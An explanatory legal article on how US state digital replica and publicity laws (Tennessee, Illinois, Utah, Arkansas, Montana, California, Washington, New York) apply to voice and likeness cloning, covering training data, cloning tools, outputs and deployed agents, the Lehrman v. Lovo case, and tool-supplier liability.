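# Do digital replica laws regulate training data, AI outputs or deployed agents?

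## What is a digital replica, and at which points can a law act on it?

A digital replica is a realistic computer-made copy of a real person's voice or appearance. Most digital replica laws apply once someone publishes a replica. A few also cover tools built for copying people, and almost none governs the recordings and pictures used to train AI models.

Legislators define digital replicas in different ways. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study that urged Congress to pass a federal replica law, uses the term for any video, image or audio recording that has been digitally made or altered to depict a person realistically but falsely. This includes recordings made without AI and recordings the person agreed to. The musician Randy Travis, who has had limited speech since a stroke, used generative AI to release his first new song in over a decade.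 Drake and The Weeknd did not know about "Heart on My Sleeve", a 2023 song with AI copies of their voices, before its release. MultiState's *Lawmakers Propose Right of Publicity Protections for Digital Replicas* (2025), a review of state bills, uses "deepfake" only for copies meant to deceive, harass or embarrass, and treats a digital replica as normally an authorised copy. The Copyright Office uses the two terms interchangeably, which is more practical because the same recording can be lawful or unlawful depending on whether the person consented.

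Most of the new statutes build on the right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity. A federal appeals court coined the phrase in 1953. A majority of states now recognise the right, by statute, court decision or both, but no federal law does. It can extend well beyond realistic copies. In California it once covered an advertisement in which a robot in a long gown turned letters on a game-show set, because the robot called the presenter Vanna White to mind, even though the advertiser had used neither her name nor her image. In many states, however, the right covers only commercial uses, so it does not cover a fake recording that a classmate spreads out of malice. WashU Law's *Regulating AI and Digital Replicas in Publicity Rights* lists recent statutes that extend or supplement the right in Arkansas, California, Illinois, Montana and New York, with effective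 dates from April 2024 to January 2026.

Copyright protects a recording of a voice actor, which is a fixed work, but not the voice in it. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), where the singer Bette Midler had sued over an imitation of her singing in a car advertisement, a federal appeals court wrote, "A voice is not copyrightable. The sounds are not 'fixed'." Section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act also expressly allows a new recording that imitates the sounds of an old one.

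A New York case applied these rules to AI copies. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, allege that the company Lovo bought recordings from them through a freelance marketplace, for $1,200 and $400, after promising to use them only internally. Lovo then sold its subscribers copies of the two voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman. Judge J. Paul Oetken (2025), in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, had to decide which claims could go forward if all this was true, and the answer differed with the use that Lovo had made of the recordings:

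- Lovo had played part of Sage's actual recording in presentations. That copyright claim survived.
- The actors claimed that training Lovo's model on their recordings also infringed copyright. Oetken dismissed this claim but let them try again, because the complaint never explained what training is or how it works.
- They claimed copyright infringement by the cloned voices themselves. This failed outright under section 114(b), since the clones produced new recordings.
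- They claimed under New York's civil rights law, which forbids using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. This survived, and the invented names did not save Lovo.

Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reported in May that Oetken had stayed the case after Lovo filed for bankruptcy, so it may never reach a decision on the facts.

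### How a voice copy is made

A text-to-speech model turns writing into audio. Its developers train it on speech from a great many people, which adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes openly released models trained on more than five million hours of speech. A model like this can speak in many voices, and there are two ways to make it speak in a particular person's voice.

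The older way is to train on that person's recordings, usually by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a working model. *Voice Cloning* (2025), a survey of the field, calls this speaker adaptation. It used to take a lot of material. For *Collecting, Curating, and Annotating Good Quality Speech deepfake dataset for Famous Figures* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two models on one to three hours of speech from each celebrity. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a Turkish system that needs one to five minutes. The software cuts the customer's uploaded recordings into pieces of 3 to 15 seconds, transcribes them and sets a tenth aside for testing. It then trains an adapter, a small add-on set of parameters, without changing the main model. Training takes about two minutes on one graphics processor. The system uses the adapter only if it beats a copy made by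 a quicker method on the recordings set aside.

That quicker kind is zero-shot cloning, and it involves no training on the person at all. *MiniMax-Speech* (2025), a technical report from the company MiniMax, sets out the steps:

1. Before release, the developers train a component called a speaker encoder together with the rest of the model, on many speakers.
2. At the moment of use, someone supplies a reference clip, a short recording of the voice they want.
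3. The encoder converts the clip, whatever its length, into a fixed-size list of numbers that captures the timbre and manner of speaking.
4. The model reads out the new text under the guidance of that list. Its parameters do not change.

The clip can be very short. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) gives 3 to 10 seconds as the norm for current systems, though Saygili and colleagues found that 20 to 30 seconds worked best in theirs. MiniMax used software to score how similar its copies were to the reference clip. In English, the copies scored 0.692 and a second real recording of the same speaker scored 0.730. In Chinese, the copies scored slightly higher than the real recording, at 0.783 against 0.750. By that measure, a copy made from a single clip is about as close to the speaker's voice as another recording of the same person. Fine-tuning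 can still produce a closer copy. On the different scale that Saygili and colleagues used, fine-tuned copies of four speakers averaged 0.77, and copies made from a clip averaged 0.65.

Fine-tuning uses a person's recording as training data, whereas zero-shot cloning uses it only as input when somebody runs the tool, and the model may never have been trained on that voice. This is the important difference for lawmakers, because even a strict rule about training data would not cover zero-shot cloning of that person. A company can delete a fine-tuned adapter without harming anything else, but if the recordings were used in the main model's original training, there is no separate file to delete.

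Faces work in much the same way, though a famous face usually gets into a general image model without anyone setting out to copy it. Developers train these models on huge collections of captioned pictures. If thousands of captions name the same film star, the model learns to associate the name with the features, and a user who types the name gets a recognisable face. The model forms at most a weak association for someone with few captioned photographs online, so a user who wants that person's face has to supply pictures, either as a reference or for fine-tuning.

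### Where a legal duty can attach

We can divide an AI system into layers by the part a legal duty attaches to. The layer furthest from the public is the training data, which consists of the recordings, images and text that developers use to set a model's parameters. A duty at this layer might require a developer to get permission before training. A reference clip is not part of this layer because the user supplies it later.

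The tool is the model, app or service that can produce replicas. Some tools exist mainly to copy named people, but many are general-purpose, and the difference between the two can be small. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes adding one small layer and a fairly short round of fine-tuning to a model that makes video with sound from a written description, but had given users no control over whose voice spoke. In a test with 30 speakers, the modified model matched reference voices more closely than five dedicated voice-cloning systems did. Lawmakers who regulate only tools built for copying have to decide whether the law covers such a model, and whether adding the layer changes the answer.

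The output is the sound, image or video that a tool produces. Courts applying older publicity law are most familiar with this layer, because an advertisement or a song is a finished work that people can play in court.

A deployed agent is an AI system in live use that converses or acts, here using a real person's voice, face or name. Saygili and colleagues built their system for telephone assistants, among other uses, and its cloned voice starts speaking about a tenth of a second after the request. Nobody hears an agent's sentences before the caller does, whereas an advertiser hears an advertisement before it goes out, and there may be no recording of the call afterwards. A version of this problem had already come up in the *Lovo* case. New York gives a person one year to sue from first publication, and Lovo had published the voices earlier than that. Oetken let the claim continue, partly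 because the software kept producing entirely new clips, which made it plausible that each new use restarted the one-year period.

### Four questions for placing a law

A statute's title rarely shows which layer it governs. Four questions about its text usually do.

A law could impose liability for collecting recordings, offering a replica tool, making a replica, publishing one or letting one talk to people. The Copyright Office recommended liability for distributing a replica to the public but not for merely making one, because it considered private experiments usually harmless. Its recommendation would therefore regulate AI outputs.

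The person who publishes a replica is often anonymous or out of reach, which is one reason to pursue the service that made it or the platform that hosts it. Under state publicity laws, courts have generally held people who help with a violation liable only if they knew about it and gave substantial assistance. For platforms, the Copyright Office favoured a safe harbor that would protect them from liability if they promptly removed unauthorised replicas after a valid complaint.

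**What must the defendant have known?** The Copyright Office would require actual knowledge both that the material was a replica of a real person and that the person had not authorised it. A looser test would also cover defendants who should have known. The choice matters most for suppliers of tools, whose knowledge depends partly on how they build the product. To fine-tune a voice, Saygili and colleagues require the speaker to read a random sentence aloud in the browser, and software compares the reading with the uploaded recordings. To copy a voice from a clip, they only require the customer to state that the speaker has agreed. The company therefore knows far more about consent for fine-tuned voices than for copies made from clips.

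Remedies differ in what they change. A takedown removes one file, and damages make the defendant pay. An injunction, a court order to stop, can end a service, but only an order about the model itself would change what the model can produce. Lovo told the actors that it had withdrawn the voices Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman, which they dispute. They also allege that Lovo trained its general model on Lehrman's recordings, and withdrawing the voices would not undo that training.

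### The voice actor's case

A hypothetical case makes the answers easier to compare. A voice actor records several hours of narration for a publisher under a contract that does not mention AI. The recordings end up in the training set of a speech model. Another company uses that model to offer a copy of the actor's voice under an invented name. A furniture shop pays to use the voice in an online advertisement, and an insurer uses it for an AI agent that talks to callers. Nobody asked the actor about any of these uses.

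| Step | Layer | Likely defendant | What a successful claim could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recordings enter the training set | Training data | The model's developer | What later models learn from, and the present model only if a court orders deletion or retraining |
| The service offers a copy of the voice | Tool | The service | Whether customers can go on buying the voice |
| The advertisement uses the voice | Output | The shop, and perhaps the site that hosts the advertisement | That advertisement |
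| The telephone agent talks to callers | Deployed agent | The insurer, and perhaps the service | The voice in future calls |

The first row would not apply if the model's developer never had the recordings and a customer of the service instead uploaded ten seconds of one of the actor's audiobooks as a reference clip. The advertisement and the calls could sound much the same, but there would be no claim about training data. Knowledge also varies along the chain. The furniture shop picked a made-up name from a menu and may honestly believe that the voice belongs to nobody. A rule that requires actual knowledge would then excuse the shop, at least until the actor writes to complain.

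## What do the state replica laws forbid?

Most state replica laws forbid using or publishing a copy of someone's voice or appearance without consent. They regulate outputs, so it rarely matters whether the copy came from a model trained on the person or from a reference clip. Some laws cover only commercial uses, while others also cover noncommercial ones. Washington's newest right applies only to copies that are likely to deceive.

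Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, counted eight states in August with statutes written for AI replicas: Tennessee, California, Illinois, New York, Utah, Arkansas, Montana and Washington. *Washington Becomes the Latest State to Expand Right of Publicity Protections*, by three media lawyers (Kalinowski, Bayard and Vallens, 2026), counted about a dozen besides Washington, including Louisiana. The counts probably differ because there is no agreed line between replica laws and older publicity laws that also cover replicas.

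### Any publication: Tennessee, Illinois and Utah

Tennessee acted first with the ELVIS Act of March 2024, which has been in force since 1 July that year. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has the full text in *ELVIS Act (Tennessee)* (2024). The act defines a voice as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it contains "the actual voice or a simulation of the voice". The definition doesn't require the simulation to be made by computer, so a human impressionist's recording could count.

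The act has an advertising clause and a publication clause. Under the advertising clause, a person is liable who "knowingly uses" somebody's voice to sell things or raise money without prior consent. Under the publication clause, a person is liable who "publishes, performs, distributes, transmits, or otherwise makes available to the public" a voice or likeness, knowing that its owner had not authorised the use. This clause requires neither a sale nor deception. A fan who posts a free song in a singer's cloned voice, under a title that admits the cloning, comes within its words. (A further clause covers suppliers of some cloning tools.)

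The 2024 act's exceptions include news, criticism, satire, parody and fleeting uses, but they apply only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment", so they give a filmmaker little protection beyond what the Constitution already provides. The act also loosened the knowledge test for newspapers, broadcasters and others who merely carry an advertisement, requiring only that they "reasonably should have known". A record company with an exclusive contract can sue, as can the singer. The act does not set a fixed sum for damages.

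Illinois has separate rules for commercial use and publication, and they differ in what the defendant must know. The older commercial rule, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0836* kept, forbids anyone to use a person's identity for commercial purposes without previous written consent, and it does not require knowledge. The publication rule, in force since 1 January 2025, forbids people to distribute a sound recording or audiovisual work to the public "with actual knowledge that the work contains an unauthorized digital replica". It applies even if the distribution is free. Films, plays and books are exempt from the commercial rule but not automatically from the publication rule, which has its own exceptions for uses such as news, criticism, satire and documentaries.

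Illinois defines a replica as something that a reasonable person would believe is a particular individual's voice or likeness "being imitated". Listeners have to recognise the person, but a recording can still count as a replica if they know it is fake.

In Illinois, someone who "materially contributes to, induces, or otherwise facilitates" another person's publication of a replica may also be liable, but only after learning that the other person is infringing. Companies that merely store or transmit files have a safe harbor if they do not know about the replica, or if they remove it quickly once they do. The act's detailed procedures follow the notice-and-takedown rules of federal copyright law.

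Since 6 May 2026, the definitions in Utah's *Abuse of Personal Identity Act* have extended beyond advertisements to "content that uses, simulates, or recreates an individual's personal identity". That identity includes a person's picture, likeness and voice, and any simulation of them by generative AI, animation or other technology. A person causes a publication by preparing such content, or asking someone else to prepare it, and submitting it to a publisher who then runs it. Publishing means providing "the instrumentality through which an advertisement or content is communicated to another person", which could describe a website as easily as a television station. The definition of "voice" covers only "a computer-generated sound", so on a literal reading an unaltered recording of a person speaking is not a voice.

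### Commercial use: Arkansas, Montana and California

Arkansas's law does not go as far as Tennessee's. Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1071* (2025) amended the state's 2016 publicity statute to protect an individual whose photograph, voice or likeness is "reproduced through means of artificial intelligence and used commercially". Those terms would not cover the fan's free song, because they require commercial use. The governor signed the bill on 26 February 2025, according to a law-firm summary, Akin's *Arkansas Protects Individuals Whose Voice or Likeness Are Replicated Through AI* (2025), which lists injunctions and damages as the remedies.

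Montana Legislature's *HB 513* (2025) gives individuals "property rights in their name, voice, and visual likeness" only if they are residents, or had their permanent home in the state when they died. A voice actor who lives in Oregon has no claim under it, even if an advertisement using a replica of their voice is heard in Montana. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and also covers some tools, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act establishing property rights over name, voice, and visual likeness*. LegiPlex's *HB 513* (2025), a bill tracker's summary written before enactment, lists damages of $50,000 for each unauthorised act, plus profits. If that figure survived into the final text, it is far above the other sums in this section.

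Section 3344 of California's Civil Code protects living people. Anyone who "knowingly uses another's name, voice, signature, photograph, or likeness" on products or in advertising without consent is liable. The word "voice" was long the law's weak point. When Bette Midler sued over the car advertisement, the appeals court found that section 3344 did not apply because the voice in the recording belonged to the backing singer who imitated her. The court let her proceed under California's judge-made law instead. A company that clones a voice could likewise argue that section 3344 does not apply, since the sound comes from a model and not from the person.

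Two recent bills amended the section, and law firms have not always distinguished between them. Senate Bill 683, signed in October 2025, added injunctions. Hunton's *California Adds Injunctive Relief to its Right of Publicity Statute* (2025) reported that it also extended liability to digital replicas. But the official digest of a later bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1111* (2026), attributes that change to the later bill, which it says would "clarify" the point. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1111 on 30 September 2026. It sets no effective date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, "a voice or likeness includes a digital replica", meaning a highly realistic computer-made representation readily identifiable as the person.

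An injured person can recover the greater of $750 or actual damages, plus the profits, and the court may add punitive damages. A person ordered to take down a replica has two business days to comply unless the order sets a different time. SB 1111 also treats using a replica with intent to impersonate as criminal false impersonation. It removed a presumption that had protected employers who used an employee's picture incidentally in an advertisement without asking first.

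### Washington: copies that deceive

Washington has protected names, voices, signatures, photographs and likenesses by statute since 1998. The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5886* (2026), which Governor Bob Ferguson signed on 16 March 2026, added a "forged digital likeness" to the list. The bill's effective date is 11 June 2026, according to its legislative history in LegiScan's *WA SB5886* (2026). Cooley's *Washington State Expands Personality Rights Law to Cover AI-Generated Deepfakes* (2026) gives the same date. Kalinowski and colleagues and Frankfurt Kurnit's *Washington State Enacts Broad Deepfake Personality Rights Law* give 10 June, but the legislative history is better evidence than the law firms' notes.

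A picture, video or recording of a real and identifiable person is a forged digital likeness only if it meets three conditions:

- Someone has digitally made or altered it to be "indistinguishable from a genuine visual representation or audio recording" of the person.
- It misrepresents the person's "appearance, speech, or conduct".
- It is "likely to deceive a reasonable person" into believing that it is genuine.

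Each condition excludes some clones. A slightly robotic clone fails the indistinguishability test, and one that reads aloud a speech the person really gave may not misrepresent anything. A clone that opens with a clear announcement may deceive nobody, though Kalinowski and colleagues point out that the statute does not settle whether a disclaimer is enough or what form it must take. The definition also covers copies "transmitted in real-time", which could matter for telephone agents.

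The three conditions restrict only the new right, and the older rights still apply. The older wording defines a "likeness" to include any "clear representation" of a person's face, body or distinctive mannerisms, so an obviously fake video may infringe without deceiving anyone. Claims over a cloned voice are harder because the act does not define "voice". An actor whose clone fails the deception test would have to persuade a court that an imitation of the voice counts as the voice. Meeting the test brings an extra remedy, because only victims of a forged digital likeness can recover noneconomic damages, for harm such as distress, even if the infringer made no money.

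Washington forbids using any of these on goods, in advertising or in fund-raising without consent, which can be oral or implied. Anyone who publishes an infringing advertisement in the state also infringes. The clause does not require knowledge, so on its wording an honest mistake is no defence. Before 2026 the infringer owed $1,500 or the actual damages, whichever was greater. The infringer now owes a civil penalty of $3,000 as well as the damages and profits. For statutory damages, one advertisement counts as one infringement however many times it plays.

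The remedies may also apply to the tool that made the output. A court can order the destruction of "plates, molds, matrices, masters, tapes" and other articles that can reproduce the infringing material. Legislators wrote this list with older technology in mind, but it arguably covers an adapter trained to produce one person's voice. It would be much harder to argue that it covers a general speech model that can copy anyone's voice from a clip.

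The right protects everyone, living or dead, wherever they live or lived. Kalinowski and colleagues know of only one other state, Indiana, with such a rule, and think that laws this broad may be unconstitutional. They note that the legislature did not amend the statute's old exceptions for films, books, news and art to mention forged digital likenesses, but they expect courts to apply those exceptions anyway. The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 1205* (2025) extended the state's criminal impersonation law to the knowing distribution of a forged digital likeness from July 2025.

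### Dead performers in California and New York

California and New York protect dead performers against some uses that their publicity statutes allow when the performer is alive. California's Section 3344 covers products and advertising, so a studio that gave a fictional character a living actor's cloned voice would probably not breach it, though the actor might have other claims. If the actor were dead, the studio would need the heirs' consent under *California AB 1836* (AGORA, 2024). That law applies to anyone who "produces, distributes, or makes available" a replica of a dead personality in an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording. The minimum liability is $10,000, and the clause does not require knowledge.

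The word "produces" is unusual. On its face, the clause covers a studio that has made a replica but not yet released it, although the Copyright Office recommended against prohibiting the mere making of a replica. A studio could respond to the new clause by citing an older subsection that limits liability under the section to uses on products and in advertising or selling. The exceptions cover news, criticism, parody, fleeting uses, and documentary or biographical portrayals that do not pass for authentic recordings.

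New York used to hold a producer liable for putting a dead performer's replica in a scripted film as a fictional character, or in a live musical performance, only if the use was "likely to deceive the public into thinking it was authorized". A conspicuous disclaimer in a film's credits and related advertisements protected the producer from liability. The New York State Senate's *S. 8391* (2025), which took effect on signing in December 2025, removed both the deception condition and the disclaimer exception. A producer who uses a dead actor's face for an invented character in a film is now liable even with a disclaimer, unless the heirs consent or one of the remaining exceptions applies.

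The same bill made three other changes that matter for voices:

- Sound recordings now count. The old clause did not mention them.
- The old definition excluded new recordings that "imitate or simulate the voice of the individual", much as federal copyright law does. That exclusion could have covered most voice clones, and the bill deleted it.
- The old definition required a copy so realistic that an observer would believe the person had really performed. The new one requires a "highly realistic" copy that is "readily identifiable" as the person, in nearly the same words as California's.

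In return, the legislature added a requirement that the user know both that the material is a replica and that the right holder has not authorised it. This is close to the test the Copyright Office proposed for a federal law. The heirs can recover $2,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater, plus profits and possibly punitive damages. A service that displays or sells the work is exempt unless it receives a good-faith notice from the heirs and fails to remove the work "as soon as is technically and practically feasible".

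The New York right belongs only to performers who had their permanent home in the state and regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living. The law professor Tyler Ochoa pointed out in a 2021 commentary, *New York's New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect*, that an uncodified section of the original act also limits the right to those who died on or after 29 May 2021. S. 8391 did not lift that limit, so the right still does not cover most dead celebrities. It lasts 40 years after death, compared with 70 in California, 50 in Illinois and, according to PolicyRisk's *Montana HB 513* (2025), 20 in Montana. In Washington the term is 75 years for people whose identity had commercial value and 10 for everyone else, according to Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity.

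### Identifiable, realistic or deceptive

The definitions set three thresholds. Tennessee and Utah require only that people can identify the person. California and New York also require a highly realistic copy. Washington's new right requires deception as well. A tinny, obviously computer-made but recognizable imitation of a well-known actor would be a "voice" in Tennessee. It would probably not be a digital replica in California, because it is not realistic, or a forged digital likeness in Washington, because it would not deceive anyone. Labeling a perfect clone does not make it less identifiable or realistic, so a label could help a defendant only under the deception test.

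The statutes with the fullest texts compare as follows.

| Law | What counts as a copy | Forbidden use | Must the defendant know? | Fixed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | An identifiable voice, real or simulated | Advertising, and any publication | Yes | None in the 2024 act |
| Illinois | A copy that a reasonable person would recognise as imitating the individual | Commercial use, and any publication | Only for publication | None in the 2024 act |
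| California, the living (from 2027) | A highly realistic, identifiable copy | Products and advertising | Yes | At least $750 |
| California, the dead | The same | Films, recordings and other expressive works | No | At least $10,000 |
| New York, dead performers | Nearly the same | Films, recordings and live music | Yes | At least $2,000 |
| Washington | An indistinguishable copy that misrepresents and deceives | Goods, advertising and fund-raising | No | $3,000 penalty, plus damages |

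### Labels for performers who do not exist

New York and California have also legislated on AI performers that don't replicate a particular person. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8420-A* (2025), a synthetic performer is a digital creation intended to look like a human performance by someone "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". A business that makes an advertisement containing one must conspicuously disclose its presence if the business has actual knowledge of it. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The duty began on 9 June 2026. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) explains that the duty arises from the performer's presence in the advertisement, whether or not the advertisement misleads anyone.

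This law regulates output by requiring a label. The business can use the performer freely and owes nobody a fee, but it has to tell the audience. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties*. The law exempts audio advertisements, uses of AI that only translate a human performer's words, and the media that carry the advertisement.

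California's version, which Newsom signed on 16 September 2026, covers voices. GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026) reproduces the text, which includes a "digital figure, voice, or representation". The law should also take effect on 1 January 2027. It applies only if the synthetic performer appears prominently, but narrating the commercial message is enough. The label must say something similar to "this performance features a synthetic performer". A violation counts as false advertising. A platform has to remove the advertisement only after a court has ruled against the advertisement and the platform has been served with the order.

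### The furniture advertisement in five states

Suppose the furniture shop's advertisement from the voice actor's case plays nationwide, the actor is alive, and listeners can recognise the voice. The table applies each statute's wording to that advertisement and to two variations.

| State | The shop does not know that the voice copies a real person | The actor has complained, and the advertisement now carries a clear "AI voice" label | A stranger who knows whose voice it is posts a free fictional story in it |
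|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Lawful, because the clause covers only knowing use | Unlawful | Unlawful, unless the First Amendment protects the story |
| Illinois | Unlawful without written consent | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Washington | Unlawful | Unlawful only if an imitation counts as the actor's "voice" | Lawful |
| California (from 2027) | Lawful, because the section covers only knowing use | Unlawful | Lawful under section 3344 |
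| New York | Probably unlawful under the older civil rights law | Probably unlawful | Probably lawful |

On the first day, the same clip is lawful in Tennessee and unlawful in Illinois. The actor's letter makes it unlawful in Tennessee, because the shop now knows the use is unauthorized. The label may make it lawful in Washington, because the voice no longer deceives anyone. In New York, the clip falls under the civil rights law that let the *Lovo* actors' claims go forward, since S. 8391 protects only the dead. An online advertiser can seldom keep a clip inside one state, so a careful one would get written consent, as Illinois and New York require.

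Much here depends on whether listeners recognise the voice. Under the Illinois commercial rule, a voice is part of someone's identity only if it identifies that person to "an ordinary, reasonable viewer or listener". Many listeners could identify a film star's voice, but very few could identify the narrator of a dozen audiobooks. California has an easier test for photographs: a viewer need only be able to reasonably determine that the person pictured is the person complaining. A little-known actor could pass that test by appearing in court. Section 3344 has no matching rule for voices, so the actor's lawyers would have to argue for one.

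If they failed, the actor would have no claim under the section. From January, though, the shop would still have to label the voice in California, because an AI voice that nobody can identify as a real person's is a synthetic performer there.

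## When is the maker of a cloning tool liable under state law?

State law rarely makes the supplier of a cloning tool liable unless the tool exists mainly to copy people without permission. Tennessee's supplier clause covers a tool whose main purpose or function is to produce a particular person's voice or picture, if the supplier knows that the person has not agreed. Utah's covers a tool intended mainly for unauthorised copying, though the person copied may have no way to sue over it. A service that clones any voice from a short clip is probably outside both clauses. No court appears to have ruled on either one.

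### Tennessee's clause, word by word

The clause on cloning tools provides the third ground for a lawsuit under the ELVIS Act, after advertising and publication (Tennessee General Assembly, *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024*, 2024).

A supplier is liable only if it distributes, transmits or "otherwise" makes the tool available, so a developer who builds a tool and keeps it private is not liable. Free downloads count. The publication clause includes the words "to the public" but the tool clause doesn't, so sending a cloning model privately to one customer may be enough. *Tennessee Law Addresses Proliferation of Deepfakes* (Levi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024), a law-firm note, points out that the wording could also cover websites that collect other developers' tools.

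The thing supplied can be an "algorithm, software, tool, or other technology, service, or device". The word "service" matters because many customers use voice cloning through a website without downloading anything.

The tool's "primary purpose or function" must be to produce the person's voice or picture. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), another law firm, noted that the act does not define this test. "Purpose" seems to refer to what the maker intended and "function" to what the tool does. Either is enough, so a model released as a harmless research demonstration could still qualify because of its function.

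The voice or picture must be that of "a particular, identifiable individual". Levi and colleagues, Davis Wright Tremaine and Rodgers (in the 2025 law-review note *All Shook Up*) instead quote a version without these words, which refers to producing "an individual's" voice "without authorization from the individual" and probably comes from an earlier draft. Rodgers concluded that the clause might reach Google and Facebook, since both offer AI tools that somebody could misuse. The enacted text gives little support for that, and even the wording Rodgers quotes requires copying to be the tool's primary purpose or function, not just a possible use.

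The supplier must also know that "distributing, transmitting, or otherwise making available the photograph, voice, or likeness" was unauthorised. The drafting is awkward because the clause forbids supplying a tool but requires knowledge about supplying a voice. Someone who uploads a model of a singer may never distribute a recording of the singer. A court would probably treat supplying the model as making the voice available, since the clause would otherwise have little effect, but a defendant could dispute this. It is not enough that the supplier should have known, because the same act applies that looser test to media that carry advertisements and legislators could have used it here.

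Under the tool clause of Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a supplier can be liable even if nobody publishes a replica. Latham & Watkins' *The ELVIS Act* calls this liability secondary, meaning liability for someone else's wrong, but the clause doesn't require anyone else to have done wrong. The clause is therefore stricter than the Illinois rule on helping a publisher.

The act's exceptions protect "the use of a name, photograph, voice, or likeness" for purposes such as parody. They may not cover a company that supplies a parody tool, because the company may not be using anybody's voice itself. Levi and colleagues thought it unclear how the act would treat such a tool even if the tool labelled every output as AI-generated.

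### Utah's two versions

Utah's clause first appeared in SB 271, the Utah Legislature's *Unauthorized Artificial Intelligence Impersonation Amendments* (2025), which took effect on 7 May 2025. It covered anyone who "knowingly distributes, sells, or licenses" a technology, software or tool whose "intended primary purpose" was to create or modify, without authorisation and for commercial purposes, content that includes a person's identity.

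SB 256, the Utah Legislature's *Identity Protection Modifications* (2026), deleted "for commercial purposes" from a year-old clause on what is described in the bill's summary as "trafficking in identity-replication tools". The change took effect on 6 May 2026. The clause now also covers programs meant for making free fan songs or mocking classmates.

Utah's law differs from Tennessee's in two ways that matter for general services. It does not require that the tool produce a particular person's voice, so a site built to copy strangers without asking could qualify. But unauthorised copying must be the tool's intended purpose, and "intended" points more to the supplier's plans than to what customers later do.

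The weakness in Utah's law is enforcement. The act treats supplying such a tool as an abuse of personal identity, but its sections on lawsuits cover only people who published content or caused its publication. A company that sells cloning software has usually done neither. A website that generates a clip and sends it to the customer is more likely to count as a publisher, because Utah defines publishing broadly. Even then, the person copied would have to show that people would be unlikely to consent to that kind of content and that the publisher took no reasonable steps to ensure consent. Prosecutors can't rely on the clause either, because the act's definition of abuse doesn't apply to its criminal penalty.

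Utah also excuses someone who publishes a replica with a clear disclosure that it is a simulation, but this exception does not cover the tool's supplier.

### Where the primary-purpose test comes from

Copyright lawyers have argued for decades about when the seller of a copying device is liable for what buyers do with it. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), film studios sued Sony because owners of its Betamax video recorder taped films from television. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that selling the recorder did not make Sony liable, because the recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Many owners taped a programme only to watch it later, which the Court considered fair use. The Court borrowed the rule from patent law, where a seller of ordinary goods is not liable just because a buyer uses them to infringe a patent. It did not want copyright owners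 to control a machine that people also used lawfully.

Congress gave less protection to devices that break digital locks. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act, which dates from 1998, forbids trafficking in a technology that meets any one of three conditions:

- Its makers designed or produced it primarily to get round a lock on copyrighted works.
- It has only limited commercially significant uses apart from that.
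- The supplier markets it for that use.

The House Judiciary Committee explained at the time that the ban was aimed at "black boxes" and left legitimate multipurpose devices alone.

Under the Betamax rule, one substantial lawful use protects the seller, even if most buyers infringe. Under a primary-purpose test, a tool with some lawful uses can still be illegal. Tennessee and Utah don't mention copyright in their clauses, but the wording is much closer to section 1201, and Utah's summary even uses the word "trafficking". Both states left out the other two conditions, including the one on marketing. (The federal NO FAKES bill has a tool clause of its own.)

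The test is meant to exclude microphones, audio editors and general speech models, which could all help someone make a replica. But it still covers some harmless tools. If a singer who is losing her speech commissions a model of her own voice, the model's only function is to produce a particular person's voice, so in Tennessee the supplier avoids liability only because she agreed.

### Three services compared

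Suppose a fan fine-tunes a speech model on a famous singer's recordings and uploads the resulting file for anyone to download. This is the easiest case for liability under Tennessee law, because the file only produces that singer's voice, and a fan who never asked for permission will usually know they don't have it. Utah's clause probably covers the fan too, since they intended people to make unauthorised recordings with the file, though the singer may struggle to sue. The hosting site's liability is less clear, because the site makes the file available but may not know about it until the singer complains. Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what users post, might then help the site, but it has an exception for intellectual property, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether that exception includes state publicity rights.

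Some general services can copy any voice from a clip. On the natural reading, the function of such a service is not the production of a particular person's voice, because no particular person is involved until a customer supplies the clip. But one can reasonably argue that it is, because each run produces the voice of one identifiable person, unlike a program with a stock computer voice. The governor's office also seemed to be describing this kind of service when it said, as quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, that the old law did not address "personalized generative AI cloning models and services that enable human impersonation".

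The knowledge condition reduces the company's risk under the broad reading. The company is liable only if it knows that "the individual" had not authorised the use, and a company with a million customers ordinarily knows nothing about most of the voices they upload. A letter from a singer would give it that knowledge about one voice. It's unclear whether the company would then have to block that voice, because the tool's primary purpose would be the same as before. In Utah, a service that most customers use for their own or licensed voices should be safe from liability.

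Suppose the same service advertises itself with celebrity voices. Section 1201 would make marketing a separate ground of liability, but under the state clauses it is only evidence of purpose, though it could be strong evidence. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held that companies that promoted their file-sharing software for copyright infringement could be liable even though the software had lawful uses. An advertisement that promises songs in fifty stars' voices makes intent much easier to prove in Utah. In Tennessee, it proves that the company knew whose voices it was offering, but a court would still have to decide whether the phrase "a particular" individual can cover fifty stars.

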